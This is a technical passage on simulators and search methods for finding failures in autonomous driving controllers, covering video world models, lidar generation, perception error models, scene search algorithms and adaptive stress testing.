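A world model is a network that has learned from a large amount of video what driving looks like, and it generates the next frames from the previous ones and the car's actions. It does not need a 3D copy of the street. NVIDIA made the world model OmniDreams by further training Cosmos, a general video model, on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. OmniDreams generates camera frames but not lidar data.

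The simulator still tracks where everything is. For each camera, it draws a plain diagram of the scene with lane lines, crossings, signs, traffic lights and a shaded box for each road user. OmniDreams turns this diagram into a realistic picture. It also uses a text description of the weather and lighting, its memory of recent frames and, at the start of a run, one real or edited image that sets the look of the street.

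In each AlpaSim cycle, the controller plans a path, and the traffic software plans the movements of the other road users. AlpaSim works out where everyone will be over the next fraction of a second and sends the paths to OmniDreams. OmniDreams draws a diagram for each frame and turns random noise into a batch of frames in two passes. AlpaSim delivers these frames to the controller at the right times, and the controller plans again.

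The single-camera version generates each batch, called a chunk, of 8 frames in 118 milliseconds on one GB300, a high-end data-centre GPU. That is 68 frames a second. The four-camera version generates 16 frames per camera in 151 milliseconds on 16 of these GPUs, or 105 frames a second for each camera. On one GPU, it generates only 12 frames a second for each camera. All these figures are for images of 1,280 by 704 pixels, generated with a fast decoder that reduces quality somewhat. On short clips, the decoder raised the FVD from 24.8 to 45.4.

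#### Why chunks delay the car

OmniDreams needs the car's position in every frame of a chunk before it can generate any of them. The car therefore has to follow a fixed path until the chunk ends, whatever appears in the frames. At 30 frames a second, a 16-frame chunk lasts 533 milliseconds.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a child becomes visible in the first frame of a chunk. Even if the controller decides to brake at once, the car must finish its current path, so it travels about 10.7 metres before it can respond. With the single-camera version's 8-frame chunks, the distance is about 5.3 metres. In a simulator that accepts a new command every tenth of a second, it would be at most 2 metres. The extra distance could turn a near miss into a collision caused by the simulator rather than the controller.

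Faster GPUs would not shorten this delay, because it is in simulated time, not computing time. The other road users' movements are also fixed for the whole chunk, so they react late to the car too. NVIDIA considered letting the controller replan during a chunk and generating the frames afterwards, but the controller would then have to drive that stretch without new images.

*ZYT-World* (2026), a newer model, generates images for seven cameras, four of them fisheye. Each step generates one unit of compressed video, which holds four ordinary frames, though the paper describes its steps as frame-wise. At the 10 frames a second of its training clips, each step covers 0.4 seconds, longer than an OmniDreams single-camera chunk. The model runs at 4 frames a second on two GPUs.

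*Point as Skeleton* (Wong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) generates one frame per simulator step. Without information about where vehicles were going, its model tended to leave slow or partly hidden vehicles standing still. Giving the model the controller's planned path and a traffic forecast improved the motion, but the controller may change its plan after receiving the new frame, and traces of the old plan then stay in the model's memory. To solve this, the method saves the model's internal state before the model receives the forecast and restores that state for the next frame. It also projects coloured lidar points from the recorded drive into each camera view, which keeps the street from changing during the run. The images are small, at most 448 by 256 pixels.

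#### Drift and invention

A world model's output becomes its next input, so small errors build up. In 20-second runs, the FVD of OmniDreams rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 151.0, 202.5 and then 268.4 in the last five. After an earlier stage of training, the figure for the last five seconds was 409.2. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes the quality as decent even after minutes, but the simulator is more likely to have caused a failure 18 seconds into a run than one after three seconds. Testers can reduce this risk by starting the run shortly before the hazard.

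The model's memory is also short. The four-camera version keeps the last 32 frames, about one second, plus information from the first image. If the car leaves a corner and later returns, the model may draw a different building there. *ZYT-World* addresses this with a separate memory of places, trained on pairs of routes through the same street.

The simulator takes each object's position from the diagram, but the network may not draw the object exactly there. The picture can also contain objects that are missing from the diagram. For example, NVIDIA trained a variant of OmniDreams in which the tester can add something unusual to the first image, such as a strange animal, and the model generates its movements. The simulator has no position for the animal, so it cannot determine whether the car hit it.

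In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera frames and lidar scans. It is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D worlds, with extra training to turn knowledge from ordinary video into scans like those of Waymo's own lidar. Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, by changing the layout of roads, signals and road users, or by entering text. The examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation with all of Waymo's sensors. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. It is unclear how accurate the simulated lidar is, particularly for an object like an elephant that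 the fleet has probably never scanned.

#### Lidar one frame at a time

*LaGen* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) generates lidar scans one frame at a time, starting from a single real scan. For each new frame, the simulator supplies the car's motion and a box around every object. LaGen takes the previous scan, moves the points inside each box to the object's new position, and adjusts the background points for the car's motion. This gives a rough scan with holes and misplaced shadows. A network then generates a clean lidar image from noise, guided by the rough scan, the previous scan and the boxes.

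LaGen works frame by frame, so the boxes can change at any point in the run. When Zhou and colleagues moved a vehicle, the empty area behind it moved too, and when they removed one, the network filled in the road. Generating a frame takes 0.21 seconds with 10 denoising passes. Using 50 passes makes the frame slightly more accurate but takes 0.43 seconds.

Errors build up here as well. The usual measure is the Chamfer distance, which is based on the squared distance from each point in one scan to the nearest point in the other. Between the simulated and real scans, it grew from 0.50 m² after half a second to 2.34 m² after 9.5 seconds, while the average error in beam length grew from 13 to 32 centimetres, about a fifth of a car's width. To slow this growth, the researchers add noise to the previous scan during training, so that the network relies on it less. Without the noise, the Chamfer distance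 after 9 seconds was 3.16 m² instead of 2.25 m².

These measurements come from recorded drives, in which the car followed its original path. A controller that leaves the path will bring areas that no scan has covered into range, and LaGen has to generate them without measurements. LaGen also works only for spinning lidars that record one echo per pulse, and it can mix up similar objects in a crowd because it matches each box to the nearest box of the same kind.

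### Leaving out the pixels

Simulating an image is wasteful if the driving system immediately reduces it to a short list of objects. A perception error model produces that list directly. Let $W$ be the true list of objects, $S$ the sensors and $P$ the software that detects objects in their data. The model adds an error $E$ to the true list so that the result resembles what the real system would have reported:

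$$W + E \approx P(S(W)).$$

Engineers build a statistical model of detection errors by running the real detection software on recorded drives, comparing its output with the true positions, and fitting the model to the differences. The errors depend on an object's distance, direction, size and type, and on whether something hides part of it. In a test, the simulator supplies the true list of objects, the model removes or shifts some of them, and the planning software uses the altered list to drive.

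The errors also have to last for a realistic time. If the system misses a cyclist in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the cyclist in any given five consecutive frames is 1 in 100,000. Real misses tend to come in runs, for example because a truck blocks the view for two seconds, and these runs cause the crashes. Some engineers therefore use a hidden Markov model, in which the chance of a miss depends on an internal state that carries over from one frame to the next.

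This approach takes little compute and suits planning software that works from a list of objects. It does not work for an end-to-end controller, which turns sensor data into a path without first producing such a list.

#### Predicting the controller's features

*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to end-to-end controllers. The first part of such a controller, the encoder, converts sensor data into a large set of numbers called features, and the rest plans a path from them. *FlowSim* leaves the controller unchanged but replaces the encoder's output during the test.

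One method first runs the encoder on recorded drives and saves its features. A second network is then trained to predict later features from earlier ones, the map, the car's motion and the other road users' positions. Each road user's entry includes its previous position, so the network doesn't have to match road users between moments. In a test, the predicted features go directly to the controller's planner.

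The researchers tried FlowSim with two controllers, UniAD and TransFuser. UniAD's features form a grid of the ground around the car, so FlowSim shifts the grid to match the car's motion and predicts only the remaining changes. TransFuser, which combines data from several sensors, has a more compact set of features, and FlowSim generates the whole set from noise.

A step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. With UniAD, SplatAD took 0.13 seconds to render a step, and the video generator DreamForge took 92 to 726 seconds, depending on how far ahead it had to generate.

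Wu and colleagues checked the quality of the simulated data by comparing the path UniAD planned from it with the path UniAD planned from real images of the same moment. Half a second after the last real frame, the average difference was 0.53 metres with FlowSim, 0.31 metres with SplatAD and 0.30 metres with DreamForge. After four seconds, it was 0.66 metres with FlowSim and 0.99 metres with DreamForge. SplatAD, which renders any moment of the drive equally well, had a difference of 0.61 metres when UniAD's memory also came from rendered images. FlowSim reproduced UniAD's detections of other vehicles clearly better than SplatAD did, but for the planned path, which matters most in a driving test, its only advantage over SplatAD was speed.

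These figures come from recorded traffic and car movements. The only closed-loop run was a 5.5-second demonstration in which a car that had stopped at a red light drove on instead. Each step of that run started from the features of the nearest real frame. Every encoder needs its own FlowSim network, so a developer who retrains the encoder has to retrain the simulator too.

More fundamentally, a tester can change the scene only through boxes, a map and the car's motion. FlowSim's other input is the earlier features, which originate in recorded sensor data, so low sun, a dirty lens or a photograph on a wall can affect a test only if it was already in the recording. Testers can use FlowSim to study how a controller plans in a new traffic situation, but it is unsuitable for finding scenes that confuse the encoder.

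### Matching the simulator to the test

| | Game engine | Reconstruction | World model | No pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Editing scenes** | Anything with a 3D model, anywhere | Moving or removing recorded objects is easy; new ones need a model | Weather by text, road users by boxes, odd objects by image | Only what a list of objects or a map can express |
| **Leaving the recorded path** | No limit | Good nearby, then gaps and distortions | Realistic, but partly invented | Possible; little evidence for FlowSim |
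| **Lidar** | Yes, with simplified physics in CARLA | LiDARsim, UniSim, NeuRAD and SplatAD | LaGen and Waymo; not OmniDreams | No scans |
| **Cost** | High to build, moderate to run | Recording and fitting for every street; fast with splats | Heavy training; 16 GPUs for four fast cameras in OmniDreams | Very low to run, but a new model for each perception system |
| **Repeatability** | Good with fixed seeds | Good, since the same view gives the same image | Requires fixing the random noise as well | Good with fixed seeds |
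| **Known geometry** | Exact | Close, where the recording covered it | Known for boxes and map, but the image may not match | Exact for objects, with no surfaces |

A game engine is the best choice for searching through thousands of scenes with varying numbers of objects, because the controller can go anywhere and the simulator can measure every gap, as a robustness score requires. If the controller uses lidar, the tester should first copy the real sensor's beam pattern and range, shorten the time steps, and replace random dropping of lidar points with a pattern closer to the sensor's real losses. Plain ray casting is enough for a controller like Elimelech and colleagues', which drives among round obstacles on an otherwise empty track.

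Reconstruction suits small changes to a real drive, such as a car ahead that brakes harder than it did in the recording. The images are close to what the controller will receive on that road, as long as it keeps its car within a few metres of the recorded path. This limit makes reconstruction a poor choice for an open-ended search, in which the most interesting runs often go far off course.

World models are most useful for things that are hard to build or record, like snow on a particular street or furniture falling from a truck. Tests that use them should be short, and because the models generate their output in chunks, testers should not trust a collision that depends on a few tenths of a second of braking. Perception error models suit planning software that takes a list of objects as input. FlowSim could be a quick first filter for end-to-end controllers in ordinary traffic, and testers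 could then rerun the failures with real or rendered images.

Testers can also combine these methods. They can search for failures in a game engine, then rebuild the failing scenes in a reconstruction or world model. If a failure disappears in the rebuilt scene, the game engine's graphics may have caused it.

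## Searching for static scenes that make the controller fail

A tester with a description of the environment, a specification and a simulator still has to choose which scenes to run. A single run in CARLA can take a minute or more, as Viswanadha and colleagues point out, and a well-trained controller passes almost every scene. On Elimelech and colleagues' longest track, their small lidar-driven controller failed in about one random scene in 240. At a minute per run, finding one failure would take about four hours of computing, and longer for a better controller.

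The simplest search covers static scenes, in which the tester places every object before the run starts and only the ego vehicle moves. Search methods differ in how they use earlier runs to choose the next scene, and in how much the tester has to supply.

### Choosing scenes without feedback

Uniform sampling draws each scene at random, regardless of earlier results. The tester simulates the scene, checks the run against the specification and repeats this until a run fails. The method requires only a way to draw scenes, so it works with any number and kind of objects. If a fraction $p$ of scenes fail, finding a failure takes $1/p$ runs on average, but the number varies widely. For example, if one scene in 240 fails, there is a 5% chance that 720 runs will contain no failure.

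Random points also form clusters and leave gaps. A Halton sequence spreads points more evenly. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1, the values for the first variable start 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and the second variable uses thirds instead of halves. This helps cover a few variables with a small number of runs.

Random sampling is sometimes enough to find failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. They varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met its requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Explaining the failures was harder. The researchers plotted the robustness of each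 run against each variable, and one plot showed that the aircraft veered off about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings.

#### Covering arrays

Many scene variables are categories, such as a vehicle's model or colour, and failures can depend on combinations of them. In an example from Tuncali and colleagues, a pedestrian in white trousers stood near a white car. With one model of car, the camera's detection network missed the car, and with another it missed the pedestrian.

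A covering array is a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for every set of $t$ variables. Suppose a scene can be in daylight or at night, on a dry or wet road, with a car or a van. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values: day-dry-van, day-wet-car, night-dry-car and night-wet-van. The reduction in tests grows quickly with more variables. Six variables with five values each have 15,625 combinations, but 25 tests can include every pair of values.

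The tester reduces each continuous variable to a few values, chooses $t$, generates the array with a standard tool and runs every test in it. The method needs a fixed list of variables but no score. It can miss failures that require a particular combination of more than $t$ values, or that occur between the chosen values. The 100% coverage that Chandra Shekar and Arab reported corresponds to $t = 1$, which guarantees only that each value appears in at least one test.

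Tuncali and colleagues used a covering array to test a camera-driven car that meets a pedestrian stepping out in front of a parked car. The array covered every combination of values for any three of the four variables they considered critical, such as the two speeds, and for any two of the others, mostly colours. Of the 195 tests, 67 ended in a collision. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because the researchers had chosen speeds of up to 30 m/s to strain the brakes.

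Tuncali and colleagues then looked for more failures with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a scene and usually keeps those that lower the score. If a change raises the score by $\Delta$, the method still accepts it with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, so the search can escape a local minimum. With $\beta = 10$ per metre, for example, it has a 37% chance of accepting a change that adds 10 centimetres to the car's clearance. The search started from the passing runs with the lowest robustness and found five more collisions in up to 300 further simulations.

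### Learning from the scores

Simulated annealing uses only the score of the current scene. Other methods use the scores of many scenes at once.

A genetic algorithm keeps a small population of scenes and breeds new ones from the most dangerous:

1. Simulate a few random scenes and score each run.
2. Choose parents, favouring those with low scores.
3. Create new scenes by crossover, which combines objects from two parents, and by mutation, which changes objects in one parent.
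4. Simulate the new scenes, replace the old population with them and return to step 2.

The tester has to supply a score, a way to alter a scene and a way to combine two scenes (crossover). The score need not be smooth, and scenes can contain categories and varying numbers of objects. Crossover can be wasteful, however. If a crash happens because one obstacle makes the car move left just before it reaches a second obstacle, a scene that inherits only one of the two may be harmless.

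The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution instead of a population:

1. Start with a distribution over the scene's variables, such as a uniform one.
2. Draw a batch of scenes from it and simulate them.
3. Select the runs with the lowest scores, for example the lowest tenth.
4. Fit the distribution to the selected scenes and return to step 2.

Fitting a distribution to scenes that make the controller fail requires a way to score scenes and a suitable family of distributions. The fitted distribution can generate many such scenes, which is more useful than a single counterexample if the developer wants to retrain the controller on them. A common problem is that the distribution can narrow to the first kind of failure the search finds.

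The version that Viswanadha and colleagues describe divides each variable's range into equal buckets and treats the variables separately, which can hide combinations of values that cause failures. Suppose a controller fails when two parked vans are on opposite sides of the road but passes when they are on the same side. Each van then has as many failures on the left as on the right, so the counts don't help the search choose a side for either van.

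To avoid closing in too early, Viswanadha and colleagues built a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. For each variable, the sampler chooses the bucket with the highest value of

$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of tests from bucket $j$ that failed, $T_j$ is the number of tests from that bucket and $t$ is the total number of tests. After 100 tests, a bucket with three failures in ten tests has a value of 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26. A bucket with no failures in two tests has a value of 2.15, so the sampler tries that one next. In seven CARLA scenarios, the bandit sampler found slightly fewer failures than the cross-entropy sampler, but they were more varied.

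#### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation makes the most of each run by fitting a statistical model of the score:

1. Simulate a few scenes and record their scores.
2. Fit a model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score $\mu(s)$ of any untested scene $s$ and the uncertainty $\sigma(s)$ of that prediction.
3. Find the scene with the lowest value of an acquisition function, such as $\mu(s) - 2\sigma(s)$.
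4. Simulate that scene, add its score to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the model predicts that the car will clear an obstacle by 0.5 metres in scene A, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and by 0.8 metres in scene B, with an uncertainty of 0.4. The acquisition function is 0.3 for A and 0 for B. The method therefore tests B, where the car will probably have more clearance than in A but might come much closer to the obstacle.

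The prediction relies on a kernel, a formula for how similar two scenes' scores should be given how close the scenes are. The tester has to choose the kernel and usually describe each scene as a fixed-length list of continuous variables. The method works best when the score changes smoothly, so its predictions can be poor if moving an obstacle slightly makes the car pass it on the other side.

### Connecting a search method to a scene program

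VerifAI is an open-source toolkit that connects search methods to simulators. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists random sampling, Halton sequences, cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. The toolkit can take its scenes from a Scenic program, but an ordinary Scenic program samples from a fixed distribution, so a search method cannot adjust it as results come in. Fremont and colleagues solved this by adding to Scenic external parameters whose values the search method supplies.

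In the earlier program with a badly parked car, for example, the tester could replace `Range(10, 20)` with `VerifaiRange(10, 20)`. VerifAI would then choose the car's angle, and Scenic would still choose everything else at random. Each test has five steps:

1. The search method chooses values for the external parameters.
2. Scenic draws the remaining values and checks the constraints. If the scene breaks one, Scenic rejects it and by default returns a special value to the search method instead of a score.
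3. VerifAI sends the valid scene to the simulator, and the controller drives.
4. A monitor calculates the robustness of the run.
5. VerifAI passes the robustness to the search method and records the scene and the result in a table.

A tester should give the search method control of the variables most likely to affect the outcome. Variables left to Scenic act as noise, because the same values from the search method can produce a near miss in one run and an easy pass in the next. Frequent rejections also hamper Bayesian optimisation, because rejected points have no real score for it to fit.

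Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) used the *VERIFAI* toolkit to test an ego vehicle that had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down car behind them. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones from camera images. The search varied the position and angle of every object, the broken-down car's colour, and the ego vehicle's cruising speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the ego vehicle changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car.

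### Growing a tree of scenes

Elimelech and colleagues adapted a method from robot motion planning to search for scenes that make the controller fail. A planner can find a path for a robot arm by growing a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) from the arm's starting position. In each round, it picks a random target position, finds the nearest position already in the tree, and adds a short branch from there toward the target. Random targets tend to fall in areas the tree has not reached, so the tree spreads quickly. In some rounds, the planner uses the goal as the target instead.

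In their method, meta-planning, each node of the tree is a scene together with its complete simulated run. A move changes some of the objects and simulates the new scene. The goal is any node whose run violates the specification. The tester wants only the failing scene, so the path to it does not matter.

The main version works as follows:

1. Simulate a random scene and make it the root of the tree.
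2. With 80% probability, select the node whose run came closest to failure. Otherwise, draw a random scene and select the node most similar to it.
3. Copy the selected node's scene, choose a random number of its obstacles, from one to all of them, and move each by a random amount.
4. Simulate the changed scene, reusing the part of the old run that the change does not affect.
5. Add the new scene and its run to the tree as a child of the selected node. Stop if the run failed, and otherwise return to step 2.

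Elimelech and colleagues measured how close a run came to failure by the smallest distance between the car and any obstacle or track edge. Step 2 of their pseudocode selects the node with the largest distance, but their text describes selecting the one with the smallest, so anyone who implements it should take the minimum.

The similarity in step 2 combines two distances:

$$d(s_1, s_2) = w\,d_{\text{env}}(e_1, e_2) + (1 - w)\,d_{\text{run}}(x_1, x_2).$$

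To compare two scenes, the researchers pick random points inside the obstacles of one, measure the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle in the other, repeat this with the scenes swapped, and average the results. This measure does not depend on the order of the obstacles, and the scenes can have different numbers of them. To compare the runs, they use the area between the two cars' paths. This second term matters because very different scenes can produce almost the same drive, for example if all the obstacles are out of the car's way.

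To compare runs, the planner must simulate every random scene it draws in step 2. A simplified version avoids these simulations by comparing only the environments.

The tree has two advantages over a genetic algorithm or simulated annealing. It keeps every earlier scene, so the search can return to a promising one after a series of bad moves. Each node also contains a complete run, so the search can look for violations of any specification, including a car that never reaches the finish. Older planning-based methods interfere with a run in progress and stop at the first unsafe state, so they cannot detect that kind of failure.

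#### Restarting a run midway

The planner can reuse an old run only up to the moment when the change becomes visible to the car. If $e$ is the old environment and $e'$ the new one, the planner looks for the first step at which

$$h(x_t, e) \neq h(x_t, e'),$$

where $x_t$ is the car's recorded state at step $t$. It copies the run up to that step and simulates only the rest.

Elimelech and colleagues give two ways to find the step. The generic method places the sensor at each recorded position in the new environment, generates the observation and compares it with the old one. This avoids running the controller and the physics but still requires generating sensor data. The geometric method calculates the area the sensor covers from each position and checks whether a changed obstacle overlaps it. This requires knowledge of the sensor but generates no observations.

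When the planner moves an obstacle, it can reuse the old run only until the obstacle's old or new position comes into sensor range, whichever happens first. Suppose the lidar has a range of 2 units, and the planner moves an obstacle on a straight track from 15 units to 9 units. The old run is valid until the car's sensor reaches 7 units, where the new position comes into range. If the planner had moved the obstacle from 15 to 17 units instead, it could have reused the run up to 13 units, where the old position comes into range.

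### The experiment on the winding track

Elimelech and colleagues searched for positions of three obstacles that would make their controller crash, on tracks of three lengths. They compared uniform sampling, a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation and five versions of meta-planning, and ran each method 20 times per track. They counted the scenes tested before the first failure and the total number of control steps simulated. The first two columns of results give average tests and steps on the shortest and longest tracks:

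| Method | Easy track | Hard track | Steps per test, hard track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 84 / 3,009 | 240 / 21,726 | 91 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 / 3,457 | 211 / 19,357 | 92 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 / 2,199 | 156 / 14,411 | 92 |
| Random tree, unlimited moves | 117 / 3,731 | 195 / 14,547 | 75 |
| Random tree, local moves | 112 / 3,354 | 197 / 12,673 | 64 |
| Greedy tree | 78 / 2,509 | 143 / 10,372 | 73 |
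| Simplified RRT | 57 / 1,766 | 110 / 7,518 | 68 |
| Full RRT | 72 / 2,397 | 120 / 8,250 | 69 |

The random trees select nodes at random, while the greedy tree always selects the node closest to failure. On the hard track, the simplified RRT needed about a third as much simulation as uniform sampling and about half as much as Bayesian optimisation.

Most of the simplified RRT's gain over uniform sampling came from testing fewer scenes. It cut the number of tests by a factor of 2.2 and the length of each test by a factor of 1.3. Even if it had simulated every run in full, it would have needed about 10,000 steps, fewer than the 14,411 for Bayesian optimisation.

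The saving per test was only about 25% because the planner often moved several obstacles at once. If the obstacles are spread evenly along the track, the first one moved is on average 36% of the way along. The lidar detects it about a tenth of the track before the vehicle reaches it, so roughly the first quarter of the run can be reused. By the same reasoning, moving a single obstacle each time would save about 40%. The method allows this, but the experiments did not include it. The planner would also lose the occasional large move that takes it to a new part of the search space.

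The full RRT compares runs as well as environments, but it did no better than the simplified version on the hard track. Without the extra simulations for its random scenes, its average would have been 99 tests and 6,371 steps. Comparing runs therefore seems to guide the search better, but on this track the improvement did not make up for the extra simulations.

On the easy track, the genetic algorithm and both random trees did worse than uniform sampling. Elimelech and colleagues suggest that the extra complexity was counterproductive on such an easy problem, but the differences could also be due to chance. With uniform sampling, the standard deviation of the number of tests until the first failure is about equal to the mean, so an average of 84 over 20 attempts has a standard error of about 19. If the other methods vary as much, chance could explain each of the three differences in the number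 of tests.

The same calculation for the hard track gives 240 ± 54 tests for uniform sampling, 156 ± 35 for Bayesian optimisation and 110 ± 25 for the simplified RRT. The RRT's advantage over uniform sampling is probably real. It is less certain that the RRT needs fewer tests than Bayesian optimisation, although it was ahead on all three tracks.

The comparison also put Bayesian optimisation at a disadvantage. Elimelech and colleagues used a software package's default settings, and the three fixed obstacle slots made the model treat the six possible orders of the same obstacles as different scenes. A kernel that ignores the order might have done better. The genetic algorithm's figures also call for some caution, because its reported step count on the medium track rose from 10,030 in the 2024 preprint to 12,586 in the 2026 journal version, for the same number of tests. The later figure is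 more plausible because it makes the average run about as long as those of the other methods that simulate every run in full.

### How far the savings carry over

The experiment used one controller, a lightweight simulator and three static obstacles. Because the number of obstacles never changed, the experiment did not test the planner's ability to add and remove objects, which an open environment would require. Elimelech and colleagues do not claim that their method will always do better. Its advantage in the number of tests could carry over to other settings, but this experiment can't show by how much. The saving from restarting midway depends on conditions that the winding track happened to meet.

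Rendering often takes most of the computing time in a realistic simulator. Suppose it takes 80%, the controller 15% and the physics 5%, and a change becomes visible a quarter of the way through the run. The generic check saves only 5% of the run's computing time because it has to render the first quarter again to compare the images, while the geometric check saves the full 25%.

Restarting also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Corso and colleagues warn that planning methods generally need to load a chosen state or replay part of a run exactly, which some simulators cannot easily do. If the physics is repeatable, the tester can replay the recorded commands from the start with the cameras switched off. In the example, this would still save about 24% of the run. If the controller has a memory, the tester must also restore its earlier internal state or observations.

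A long sensor range is harder to work around. The winding track was 22 units long, and the lidar there reached only 2 units. On a straight street, a camera can pick up a parked van from the start of the run, which leaves nothing to reuse. Bends and buildings help by hiding objects until the car is close. Ignoring a change that affects only a few distant pixels is risky because the controller could react to them, and the reused part would then no longer match a real run.

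Changing an object can alter the camera image before the object itself comes into view. A truck around a corner may cast a shadow across the road ahead, and a bright object can make the camera's automatic exposure darken the whole image. A geometric check that considers only the object's outline would restart the run too late. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet's performance fluctuated on clear afternoons as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and that the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. The geometric check should therefore include shadows and reflections, and a fixed exposure makes it more reliable. Changing the time of day alters the whole image from the first frame, so the run has to start again from the beginning.

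A change to the scene can also affect the ego vehicle indirectly, through other traffic. If the tester moves a parked van, a driver on a side street may have to wait behind it and reach the junction two seconds later. The other cars' positions from the earlier run are then wrong before the ego vehicle has detected the van. The simulation therefore has to restart from the moment the change first affects any road user, with every vehicle's position, plans and random numbers restored.

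To restart a run correctly with a world model, the tester must also restore the model's memory of earlier frames and the random noise from the old run. This is feasible, since *Point as Skeleton* saves and restores its model's memory for a different purpose. But changing the first image or the text description can affect every frame.

An incorrect restart can produce a false counterexample or hide a real failure. The tester can catch false counterexamples with little computation by simulating each counterexample again from the beginning. Hidden failures are harder to detect, but rerunning a sample of the passing scenes in full would show how often restarting changes the result.

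### Which method to choose

A tester can sensibly start with a few hundred random or Halton scenes. These provide a baseline for more sophisticated methods, and if the controller fails in many of them, as with TaxiNet, the tester can go straight to explaining the failures. If most variables are categorical, a covering array of pairs or triples is a better start.

If failures are rare, the choice depends mainly on how the tester can describe and score the scenes:

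- **A few continuous variables and a smooth score:** Bayesian optimisation, especially when each run is very expensive.
- **Many failing scenes wanted for retraining:** the cross-entropy method, or the bandit sampler if variety matters more than quantity.
- **A varying number of objects:** a genetic algorithm or meta-planning. Meta-planning has the better results so far, and its advantage grows if the simulator can restart midway.
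- **No useful score:** uniform sampling, or a random tree if restarting is cheap. On the hard track, the random trees used 33% to 42% less simulation than uniform sampling without any score.

Adding computers can save more time than choosing a better search method. With five simulators running in parallel, Viswanadha and colleagues completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in the same time. If five computers shared the uniform search on the hard track, each would simulate about 4,300 steps, fewer than the 7,518 that the best planner needed on a single computer. A planner could also expand several nodes at once, but Elimelech and colleagues left that for future work.

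Testers who compare methods on their own controller should measure total computing time, including rendering and the search method's own calculations, and repeat each search with different random seeds. They should also keep searching after the first failure. The winding-track experiment measured only the time to one crash, and a method that finds one quickly may then find mostly slight variations of the same crash.

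## Generating difficult traffic and unusual objects

Six numbers were enough to describe a scene on the winding track because its three obstacles stayed still. When other road users move, the tester also has to choose what each one does throughout the run. A 20-second run with four other cars, each receiving a steering and an acceleration command four times a second, requires 4 × 80 × 2 = 640 numbers for these commands.

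The other cars could simply ram the ego vehicle, so the hard part is finding a collision that reveals a weakness in the controller.

### One cut-in at three distances

Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 20 m/s when another car moves into its lane at 12 m/s. There is traffic on both sides, so the ego vehicle cannot swerve, and its controller takes half a second to start braking. The gap $g$ shrinks by 4 metres in that half-second. To lose the 8 m/s difference in speed before the gap closes, the ego vehicle then needs a deceleration of

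$$a = \frac{8^2}{2\,(g - 4)}.$$

The frequencies in this table are invented:

| Gap at the cut-in | Braking needed | Share of cut-ins | What a collision would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 m/s² | 1 in 100 | The controller mishandled an ordinary hazard. |
| 10 m | 5.3 m/s² | 1 in 10,000 | It braked too late or too gently, but a driver who needs a full second to react would crash too. |
| 6 m | 16 m/s² | 1 in 1,000,000 | Very little, since a car can brake at only about 8 m/s². |

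A search that rewards only small clearances will end up at 6 metres, where a collision is certain. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that most methods cannot make scenarios both realistic and dangerous. Researchers have tried several constraints to keep the search near the top of the table, but each has drawbacks.

### Rewarding likely failures

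Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a system that prevents mid-air collisions between aircraft. The method treats the tester's side as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent here is a program that controls everything random in the simulation. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop:

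1. The agent chooses disturbances, such as an acceleration for each pedestrian and an error for each sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies them, and the system under test responds.
3. The simulator reports whether a failure has occurred and how likely the disturbances were.
4. A formula turns that report into a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent.

The agent sets every random element, so the same actions always produce the same run, and the agent can return to any moment by replaying them.

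Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how far the disturbance is from typical behaviour, in standard deviations. The agent therefore has to cause a collision with as little unusual behaviour as it can.

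$M$ is only a stand-in for probability, and it penalizes extreme actions lightly. One action nine standard deviations from the mean gets a penalty of 2.3, while four actions of one standard deviation each get a total penalty of 2.8. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assumed, the four smaller actions are far more likely.

The car drove at 25 mph and followed simple rules that made it ignore anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. In two of the three set-ups, the agent made a pedestrian turn towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. In the other, the pedestrian started two metres further back and walked almost normally, and the car hit them because it had ignored them until they left the kerb. This collision revealed a real defect and was by far the most likely of the three.

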